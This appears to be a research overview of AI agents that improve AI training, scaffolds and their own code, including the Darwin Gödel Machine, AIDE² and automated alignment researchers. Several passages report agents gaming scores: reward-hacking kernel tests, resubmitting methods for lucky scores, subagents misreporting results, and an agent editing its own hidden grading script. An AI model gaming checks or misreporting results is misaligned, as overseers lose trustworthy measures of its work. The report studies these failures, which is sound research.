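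In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left an AI agent for two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and training became 11 per cent faster. The average gain was about half a per cent per change, which is useful but suggests small adjustments more than invention. The larger model was still fairly small, and the agent had only 630 lines of code to work on. Karpathy acknowledged that the work is far more complex at frontier scale, although he considers the remaining problem "just engineering".

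Critics replied that companies had automated this kind of search for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that the older programs were much weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The agent tuned a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so it was not improving itself.

The Shanghai system ASI-Evolve works on larger changes. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) had it redesign attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The computation required by standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. The task was to find designs that need less computation and beat DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. The researchers gave ASI-Evolve about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers to start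 from. It produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 did better than DeltaNet.

In a separate search, the system found reinforcement learning algorithms that beat GRPO, a standard method, by up to 12.5 points on a mathematics benchmark.

In a search this wide, some candidates will score well by luck. If all 1,350 designs were as good as DeltaNet and their scores differed only by random variation, the best would still score about three standard deviations above the average. Researchers can correct for this by retraining the top designs from scratch, but validating one architecture takes tens to hundreds of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

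Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, separated early winners from final ones when they searched for a better optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. At each training step,

new parameters = old parameters − η · U

where η sets the size of the step and U is the direction and relative strength of the change. OPTScientist's agents search for better ways to calculate U. They write candidates in a restricted programming language, which lets a compiler reject many invalid ones before any training starts, and the survivors move on to progressively larger tests.

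The winner, RS-MR, beat Muon, a strong human-designed optimiser, while using about the same amount of memory. Li and colleagues chose RS-MR because it did best in longer runs, so a search that had stopped at the short trials might have picked something worse. The comparison with Muon comes from their own benchmark. RS-MR updates only the model's large matrices, and a standard optimiser handles the other parameters.

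A search can also adapt too closely to the tasks that guide it. *RSI-Opt* (2026) studies agents that watch a training run and rewrite the optimiser while the model is learning. The agents carry lessons from one run to the next, such as reusable code and procedures for adjusting the training schedule. The researchers evolved the agents on three tasks, then tested them on tasks they had not seen. Performance on unseen machine learning tasks peaked early, and further evolution increasingly fitted the agents to the three training tasks. A researcher who plotted only the training scores could mistake this for continuing general improvement.

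Small models are also misleading because they are unusually hard to tune, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes. Results depend heavily on settings such as how long training takes to reach its full step size. If that setting is wrong for the small model, a change that happens to compensate for it will look like a better method but do nothing for a large model with good settings. The paper recommends exploring the settings thoroughly at small scale, then using simple rules to adjust them for larger models. Each early experiment then needs more runs, but fewer large experiments should be wasted. Small experiments can also undervalue a method, since some past algorithmic improvements gained more at frontier scale than at small scale.

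AI agents have also worked out a complete training recipe for a model small by today's standards but large enough to be useful. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents carried out all the training after pretraining for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The work took 104 hours and cost about $12,000. On tests the agents did not know existed, their model scored 48.2, against 47.9 for Alibaba's finished version.

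That is closer to a tie than a victory, and stronger models had produced much of the public training data the agents used. Still, the agents reached a professional standard on tests they could not have tailored their work to. Among all these results, the only gain measured for a frontier training run is AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

Cunningham and colleagues argue that a growth spurt driven by AI's progress on one part of the work would be temporary, partly because a process AI does not improve can come to make up most of the total cost.

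In their example, training consists of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. A₁ is the efficiency of the first process, A₂ that of the second, and AI improves only the second. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

In a hypothetical example, the total cost starts at 1, with 0.1 from the first process and 0.9 from the second. AI doubles A₂ in the first year and then gets better at raising it, so each further doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

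| Doublings of A₂ | Cost of first process (1/A₁) | Cost of second process (1/A₂) | Overall efficiency (A) | Months for this doubling | Growth of A, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.450 | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.82-fold |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 2.02-fold |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.113 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 2.13-fold |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 2.07-fold |
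| 5 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.87-fold |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 1.63-fold |

Overall progress accelerates for a little over two years. It then slows, even though AI is improving the second process faster than ever, because the first process now accounts for most of the cost. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals the second process's share of the total cost. This share falls from 0.9 at the start to 0.12 after six doublings of A₂, and the feedback through A₂ weakens with it.

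Overall efficiency can never exceed 10 unless the first process improves. A forecaster could calculate this limit at the start from how the original cost was divided, but a curve fitted to the first three doublings would show only acceleration.

A spurt can also end because the component has little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50 per cent efficiency, which can at most become twice as fast. If AI made it 32 per cent faster, as AlphaEvolve did with FlashAttention, its efficiency would rise to 66 per cent, and later work could speed it up by at most another factor of about 1.5. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

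The gains that are easiest for AI to find may often be limited in size, which would weaken the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, and less with architectures, which take more. Kernels are quick to test, but the chip limits how fast they can run. Every serious test of a new architecture requires a training run, though the potential gains have no such obvious limit.

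AI could start another spurt by improving the process it had not yet improved. If it doubled the efficiency of the first process after the sixth doubling in the table, overall efficiency would rise from 8.8 to 15.6, whereas a seventh doubling of A₂ would raise it only to 9.3.

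## Does an agent that rewrites its own code become better at rewriting it?

AlphaEvolve can speed up a kernel, but it benefits only after Google has used the faster kernel to train a later Gemini model and put that model into the search. A coding agent can benefit from its own changes much sooner. Its scaffold is an ordinary program, so the agent can edit its own instructions, tools and memory, and the edited agent can make the next change. The process speeds up only if the edited agent makes better changes than the old one did.

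### Testing one improver against another

Suppose an agent solves 20 per cent of a set of programming tasks, rewrites itself, and then solves 50 per cent. It may have learned to try each task several times and keep the best answer. That helps it fix bugs, but it may not help it work out what is wrong with its own code.

A direct test uses the old and the new agent as improvers. Each gets a copy of the same third agent, A, with the same tasks and the same budget, and tries to make A better. For an improver M,

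gain(M) = score of the best agent M produces from A − score of A

If A starts at 30 per cent and both improvers raise it to 40, the new agent is no better at improving agents than the old one, even though its own benchmark score has more than doubled. If the new agent instead raises A to 45, it adds 15 points compared with the old agent's 10, so one step of the self-improvement loop has improved.

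Passing this test would not guarantee that improvement accelerates. Both improvers in the test start from A, but in a real loop the new agent has to improve itself, and further gains may be harder to find from that starting point.

### From proof to trial

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, would not need such experiments. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that searches for a proof that a change to its own code would increase its expected utility, meaning how well it would meet its goals on average, and makes the change only once it has the proof.

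In practice, nobody can prove that a code change will improve an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the effect of adding a seemingly useful tool, such as one for running tests, depends on the model's training and on the task. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Later systems therefore try each change and check whether the score goes up. This is practical, but a change can pass by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

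### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. It keeps this agent and its working descendants in an archive, and each round begins by drawing a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has children yet. After nine working children, it has almost lost that advantage. Weak agents stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score at first can make a better one possible later.

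In the next step, self-modification, a language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at the benchmark, picks one general improvement and writes it up as a software request. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child. The system then tests the child on ten benchmark tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. The system discards children that do not run or can no longer edit code, and adds the others to the archive, even if they score lower than their parents.

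Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, using models from 2024 and early 2025. On SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Among open-source agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, the best scored 51 per cent on the same tasks. On Polyglot, which uses exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included learning to edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose between them. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

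To measure the contribution of self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. It reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. On a 50-task part of Polyglot, it reached 28 per cent, compared with 38 for the full system. A version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent, scored lower still, with 23 per cent on SWE-bench and 14 per cent on Polyglot.

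The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence about rewriting skill. On SWE-bench it was 51 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent when the original agent did the rewriting. But the two improvers worked on different parents, and the full run cost more than twice as much as the other, which cost about $10,000. More money might not have closed the 11-point gap, since the fixed improver's gains had tapered off early, but this experiment can't show how much of that gap came from better rewriting.

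*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes another agent that improves its own code. Its authors hoped that gains in coding ability would compound over later rounds. When Zhang and colleagues imitated this approach, always building on the best agent so far, the resulting agent scored 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, about the same as one produced by an improver that never changed.

### Making the improver editable

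The Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to improve by following instructions that people wrote and that it cannot change. It also relies on improvements in coding skill making the agent better at modifying itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would probably not get better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the code that does the rewriting editable too. Their agent is a single program, with one part that does the task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself. They let it evolve for 100 rounds on predicting which papers AI conferences had accepted and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. During these runs, the rewriting part added a record of past scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done.

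The researchers then compared the evolved improvers with the original one on a new task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver started with the same simple marking agent and rewrote it for 50 rounds, while the improver itself stayed fixed. Over five runs, the median gain in accuracy was zero with the original improver and 0.62 with the evolved ones. When the researchers transferred only the evolved task-solving part and kept the original improver, the gain was 0.10. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing on the new task, even though people had adapted that system's instructions to the two earlier tasks.

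This is the clearest sign so far that an agent can get better at improving agents, and that the skill can transfer. But the size of the gain is misleading, because the simple marking agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the 0.62 came from fixing that. An improver has less to gain when it starts with a competent agent. When the researchers gave an evolved improver a human-designed marking program, 200 rounds raised the program's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

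The advantage also shrank over time. In a longer experiment, both improvers could edit themselves for 200 rounds on the marking task. The one with earlier experience reached 0.64 and the one without reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave a faster start, but it may not have raised the level at which progress stopped. On Polyglot, the editable improver did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

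*SelfSearch* (2026) instead has an agent learn from records of its own earlier rewrites. Each record contains what the agent did, the code it changed and the results of checks. The agent can edit all of its code, and it can improve before seeing the tasks researchers will test it on. The resulting scaffolds also worked with models from other families. But higher scores on those benchmark tasks don't show whether a later agent would learn more from the same records than an earlier one.

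### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco offers a program that repeatedly rewrites a customer's code to improve a chosen measure, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that such programs can improve themselves. Weco claimed the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works when it announced its AIDE² system in July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). The company's later paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes narrower claims.

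AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system grades each new version by its average score on hidden data and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so a version with a higher grade used the money better.

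The system ran unattended for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites.

The first version always built on its best solution and put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The last version divided its attempts among five strategies and used a short summary instead of the full history. The summary made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and shorter prompts can leave room for more attempts on a fixed budget.

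Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks. The last version matched or beat the human-built agent on all four, but version 47, an earlier one, did better than the last version on two of them.

The same human-built agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run, although the paper calls the run recursive. Each round edited the code that the previous round had improved, but the improved agents never did any of the rewriting themselves. The run resembles the example in the first section, where a company leaves model 1 to tune the training code for a year.

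In a separate experiment, which Srikanth and colleagues call the ignition test, Weco put version 47 in the outer loop to improve a copy of itself, and compared it with the human-built agent doing the same job. Each agent had three runs of 50 rewrites. The average final grades were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent. Version 47 came close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites, and the human-built agent after about 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to show that version 47 was faster. They wrote that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

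The final grades may be so similar because there was little left to gain. The eight-day run had also ended close to them, at 0.778, and a ceiling near 0.78 would hide a difference between the improvers. If there was such a ceiling, the number of rewrites needed to reach a given grade would be a better measure than the final grade. The experiment also left out the first version of the agent, so version 47 could have become a much better improver than that version even though it only matched the human-built agent.

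Srikanth and colleagues therefore claim that a loop can improve a scaffold and that the gains transfer to new tasks, but not that the improved agent is better at making improvements. A review, *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), lists the eight-day run among documented results and treats it as an open question whether gains compound beyond limited benchmarks. The review repeats Weco's figures and does not independently confirm them.

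### Higher scores without greater ability

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. An agent might write code that works only for the cases in a test, or make a program faster only when it is being timed. This does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in ordinary software, where it produces one bad program, because the agent with the inflated score can become the parent of the next generation or do the next round of rewriting. That agent is no better at rewriting than its predecessor, so improvement stops carrying over from one round to the next while the recorded scores keep rising. Its descendants may also inherit the hack.

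A lucky grade can do similar damage. Under AIDE²'s rule, a version whose grade is two points too high by chance stays in place until another version beats that grade, so a real improvement of one point would probably fail to replace it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail the later search.

Hidden tests are the main defence against reward hacking. In AIDE², the research agent has access only to the public score, while the outer loop selects on the hidden one. To check for reward hacking, the researchers asked the agents to speed up kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection. They then put the kernels into programs that train small models and measured how much of the speed-up remained. The first version hacked the test in 55 per cent of cases and the last in 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases,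 so the last version hacked the test about three fewer times than the human-built agent. The decline is encouraging because the loop never selected for it, but a rate of about one in three is still high for an agent whose scores determine what happens next.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a weaker barrier because the model that suggests improvements receives the benchmark's private tests, although the coding agent does not have access to them while solving the tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of agents memorising answers. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, and memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain why this was twice the starting agent's score.

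A hidden test protects the loop only while the agent cannot change it. In AIDE², one task's hidden scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the last version of the agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch repaired the test instead of exploiting it, but the agent's code could evidently affect its own grading. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement". They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change their own criteria or methods of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. Such a system could reach a perfect score by making its tests easier. According to Der Spiegel (2026), the researcher Zitong Yang warns of a different problem, that a loop may halt after the first round if the AI cannot tell whether its work is any good.

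### The model inside stays the same

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and AIDE² all improve the scaffold and leave the language model's parameters unchanged. A scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, by giving it better tools or a second attempt, but the model still has to supply the ideas, write the code and propose the next change to the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that this limits what the Darwin Gödel Machine can achieve.

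How much a scaffold adds also depends on the model, so each new model may need its own curve. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent, a larger gain than with the model used in the search. On Polyglot, the search used OpenAI's o3-mini and more than doubled that model's score, but the same evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

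An agent that could train a new model would not face this limit, and Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version rewrite its own training program. Testing a new scaffold on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost them about $350, but testing a change to the model would require a training run.

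## How much AI research can AI carry out without people?

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and AI searched for a solution with a higher score. In a full research project, someone has to choose a question, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and decide what to do next. If AI can do only some of these steps, the rest go only as fast as people can do them, and a better model speeds up the next round by less than one would expect from its scores.

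### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether AI agents can carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the research questions behind two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

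The first question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second called for an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect, without access to the right answers, when a model lost accuracy because new data differed from its earlier examples.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, separate credit for GPUs, access to the web, and a deadline of five days. The original authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches. During the runs, people extended the deadline to six days, fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing.

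The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. The reviewers criticised poorly chosen data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing that obscured what the agents had done. They found a few minor results interesting. Twelve collaborators on the project had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept beforehand, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

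### Strengths and weaknesses at each step

People chose the questions, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether agents can choose them. The agents' first hypotheses were good, and both original authors found them similar to their own early ideas. But when *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared four agents on 25 scientific machine learning tasks, the agents mostly used the same general engineering techniques rather than ideas specific to each problem.

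**Experimental design** was much weaker. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, trained models on text typical of each trait, and measured success largely by counting words associated with the trait, so a model could score well just by copying the vocabulary. The alarm agent tested its ideas almost entirely on artificial changes to data.

The agents were best at coding and running experiments. They repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except the fault in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the agents used their resources badly. Each spent less than half of its model credit, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper.

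The agents **interpreted results** honestly but sometimes illogically. They gave up attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. But after a handful of signals from inside the model failed to work as an alarm, the second agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

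The agents did worst at deciding what to do next. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the flaws that human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a new approach.

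Better scaffolds might help. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data and keeping records, because training a model takes more than coding. But when Kirgis and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve their scaffold after some pilot runs, it did not fix the main problems. It made sweeping changes based on single observations, the same mistake it was trying to correct in the agents.

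A second run of the alarm project, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, had similar weaknesses. This agent did test its ideas on real data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left little for developing the best one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway RSI is near. Still, the criticisms were specific and the AI reviewers made many of them too, so bias probably explains little of the result. The result's importance for RSI is less clear, because nobody outside the frontier companies knows how much of their progress depends on this kind of open-ended research.

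An earlier result had looked more promising. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025, its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. However, workshops usually have a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference. Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer who can generate papers cheaply can also keep submitting them. If each has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, ten submissions have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one.

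### Automated alignment researchers

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on problems that could be scored automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the model to run "automated alignment researchers". These agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

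Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and got back a score. It could also read the other agents' results and reuse their code. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed share = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of n shares) over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting any benchmark. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

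For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

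A second comparison, which gives better evidence about autonomy, found that thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All the runs had access to the same published research, so the agents still drew on human ideas, but they did not need a person to choose among those ideas. The agents' methods rarely differed much from those in the literature. For the problem of models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own corrected answers.

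Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of cheating by the agents in 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

One further experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The same audit had guided these attempts, so it was not an independent test. Sonnet 5 improved the model's behaviour rather than its ability to do research, so the gain would not directly speed up the next round of improvement.

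### From small models to a 30-billion-parameter one

An agent needs little compute to repeat a half-hour training run and check whether an improvement was luck, but it needs a lot for each repeat with a large model.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could still manage the process. Their system at Amazon handled the post-training (all the training after pretraining) of a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for a public competition on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds over several weeks, eight identical agents started from the same human-written code. One kept the original method to measure random variation, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training. Another agent then used the results to plan the next round.

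| Round | Internal test score | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries, and the top human entry scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents greatly improved the model on a type of puzzle it had done poorly on, but this barely raised its leaderboard score. The next plan therefore had the agents accept a lower internal score if the leaderboard score rose.

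Shi and colleagues regard this change of plan as a discovery because the system had stopped relying on its own measure. The system responded to bad results better than the agents in the shadow evaluations did, but responding well was easier for it because it could compare two numbers and its fixed rules already gave priority to the leaderboard. The final score may be slightly too high because the same leaderboard guided the search. Nobody has repeated the campaign. The process was also not recursive, because the newly trained model never replaced the agents that trained it.

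An earlier design used separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed unfinished work to one another. It failed, partly because one agent's errors built up in the next agent's work. This is some evidence that dividing the work among specialised agents does not easily improve results.

### The newest post-training tests

*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) found that agents could outdo professionals on a narrow target. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The agents could not yet match expert teams at training a good all-round assistant. By October, the agents in *Athanor* had matched expert teams at this with a 4-billion-parameter model, helped by efficient starter code.

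*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, each running on a different AI model, six days and 1,000 GPU-hours to turn NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons, people rated the agent's assistant slightly below NVIDIA's, but the two were level after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

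Agents that used more computing did not always train better assistants. One agent stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and three of the ten trained models gave more help with harmful requests than the base model did.

A newer benchmark, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the work of building an AI system. Its six tasks range from pretraining a model to writing an agent's scaffold. In the post-training task, an agent starts with a minimal codebase and no internet access, and has 12 hours and four GPUs to build a reinforcement learning system and use it to train a coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's combined index, while the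 other ten agents averaged 0.60.

This is strong evidence that the best agents can build the systems AI research relies on. But the human baselines were existing software and published recipes, some of which the researchers had to adapt to the hardware and time limit. A team of engineers given 12 hours on the same task might have done better. The benchmark also sets a fixed objective for every task, so it doesn't test whether an agent can decide what is worth building.

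### Why a quick score makes such a difference

Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly in the shadow evaluations and well as an alignment researcher, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap. But the scaffolds and the human standards also differed. The rejected papers were compared with work that had taken people months, while the alignment methods were compared with ideas that nobody had been allowed to revise. Even so, the scores probably account for much of the gap.

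An agent that can score its attempts quickly can succeed despite poor judgement. A bad idea wastes only half an hour, and the agent needs only one good idea in 150 attempts. The score can also help it notice mistakes. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that trained a model to answer difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model scored zero on a trial of 20 questions, and the agent found that the model was copying the instructions instead of answering. The agent fixed this by changing the format of the training examples. The final model scored 30 per cent on the full test, only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

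In open-ended research, the agent must first decide what would count as a good answer. A rejection from an AI reviewer indicates that something is wrong, but a small change to the paper may not bring it closer to acceptance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on questions that are hard to check may look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI notice. In a self-improvement loop, such an error could carry over into the next model.

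Some problems also become slower to score as AI improves. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A scaling law fitted only to scored tasks could correctly predict progress on those tasks but mispredict AI progress as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between *narrow* capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which make it useful in the wider economy. Recursive self-improvement requires only the narrow ones, so algorithmic efficiency, A, could accelerate while broad capabilities did not.

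In simplified notation, let E be the total elasticity of the speed of algorithmic progress with respect to A. It includes the help from better narrow capabilities and the effect of research getting harder. Efficiency accelerates if E is above 1. Let b be the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to A. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

E + d(ln b)/d(ln A) > 1

The added term is the percentage change in b for each one per cent rise in A. If b falls by half a per cent for each such rise, E has to exceed 1.5. Suppose A doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, while b falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. Broad capabilities then grow by 32, 25 and 15 per cent, so their growth slows each year even though algorithmic progress speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people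 at optimising algorithms, but a shortage of data limits it in other areas.

They acknowledge that the division is a simplification, and that gains on easily checked tasks may spread to others. In the model, narrow capabilities also include everything that helps AI find better algorithms, which may include some of the judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. If so, high scores on kernels or post-training would overstate even the narrow capabilities that drive the loop. How much this matters depends on whether future algorithmic gains come mostly from optimising known measures or from new ideas.

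RSI Arena gives a small reason for caution about using benchmark scores to predict anything broader. Across the ten trained models, benchmark progress correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.73). The agents then had three more days to improve their models, using records of people's votes. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted human ratings, but these changes had no clear relation to changes on the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19). With only ten models and mostly small benchmark changes, the comparison could easily have missed a real link. Still, a benchmark that ranks today's models well may not predict changes, which a scaling law has to do.

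People can extend the range of scored tasks by building new benchmarks, as they did for the alignment researchers. A curve fitted during such a period would partly reflect that human work, and it could flatten if people stopped finding good ways to score the remaining problems. To check for this, researchers could test whether gains on scored tasks predict gains on shadow evaluations with each new generation of models. That would be slow, because every shadow evaluation needs an unpublished paper and days of its authors' time.

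## Can a model produce the data that trains a better model?

The supply of good human text is limited, and people can write only so many new problems and benchmarks. A model that produced its own training material would ease both shortages. Genewein and colleagues think AI is plausibly already creating better training data for its successors, and that self-generated experience may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly.

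In the basic method, the model writes many answers to each problem, a verifier rejects the wrong ones, the model trains on the rest, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

### What a model can learn from its own answers

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 mathematics problems in one try. If it has the same 20 per cent chance on every problem, the share it solves at least once in eight independent tries is

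1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

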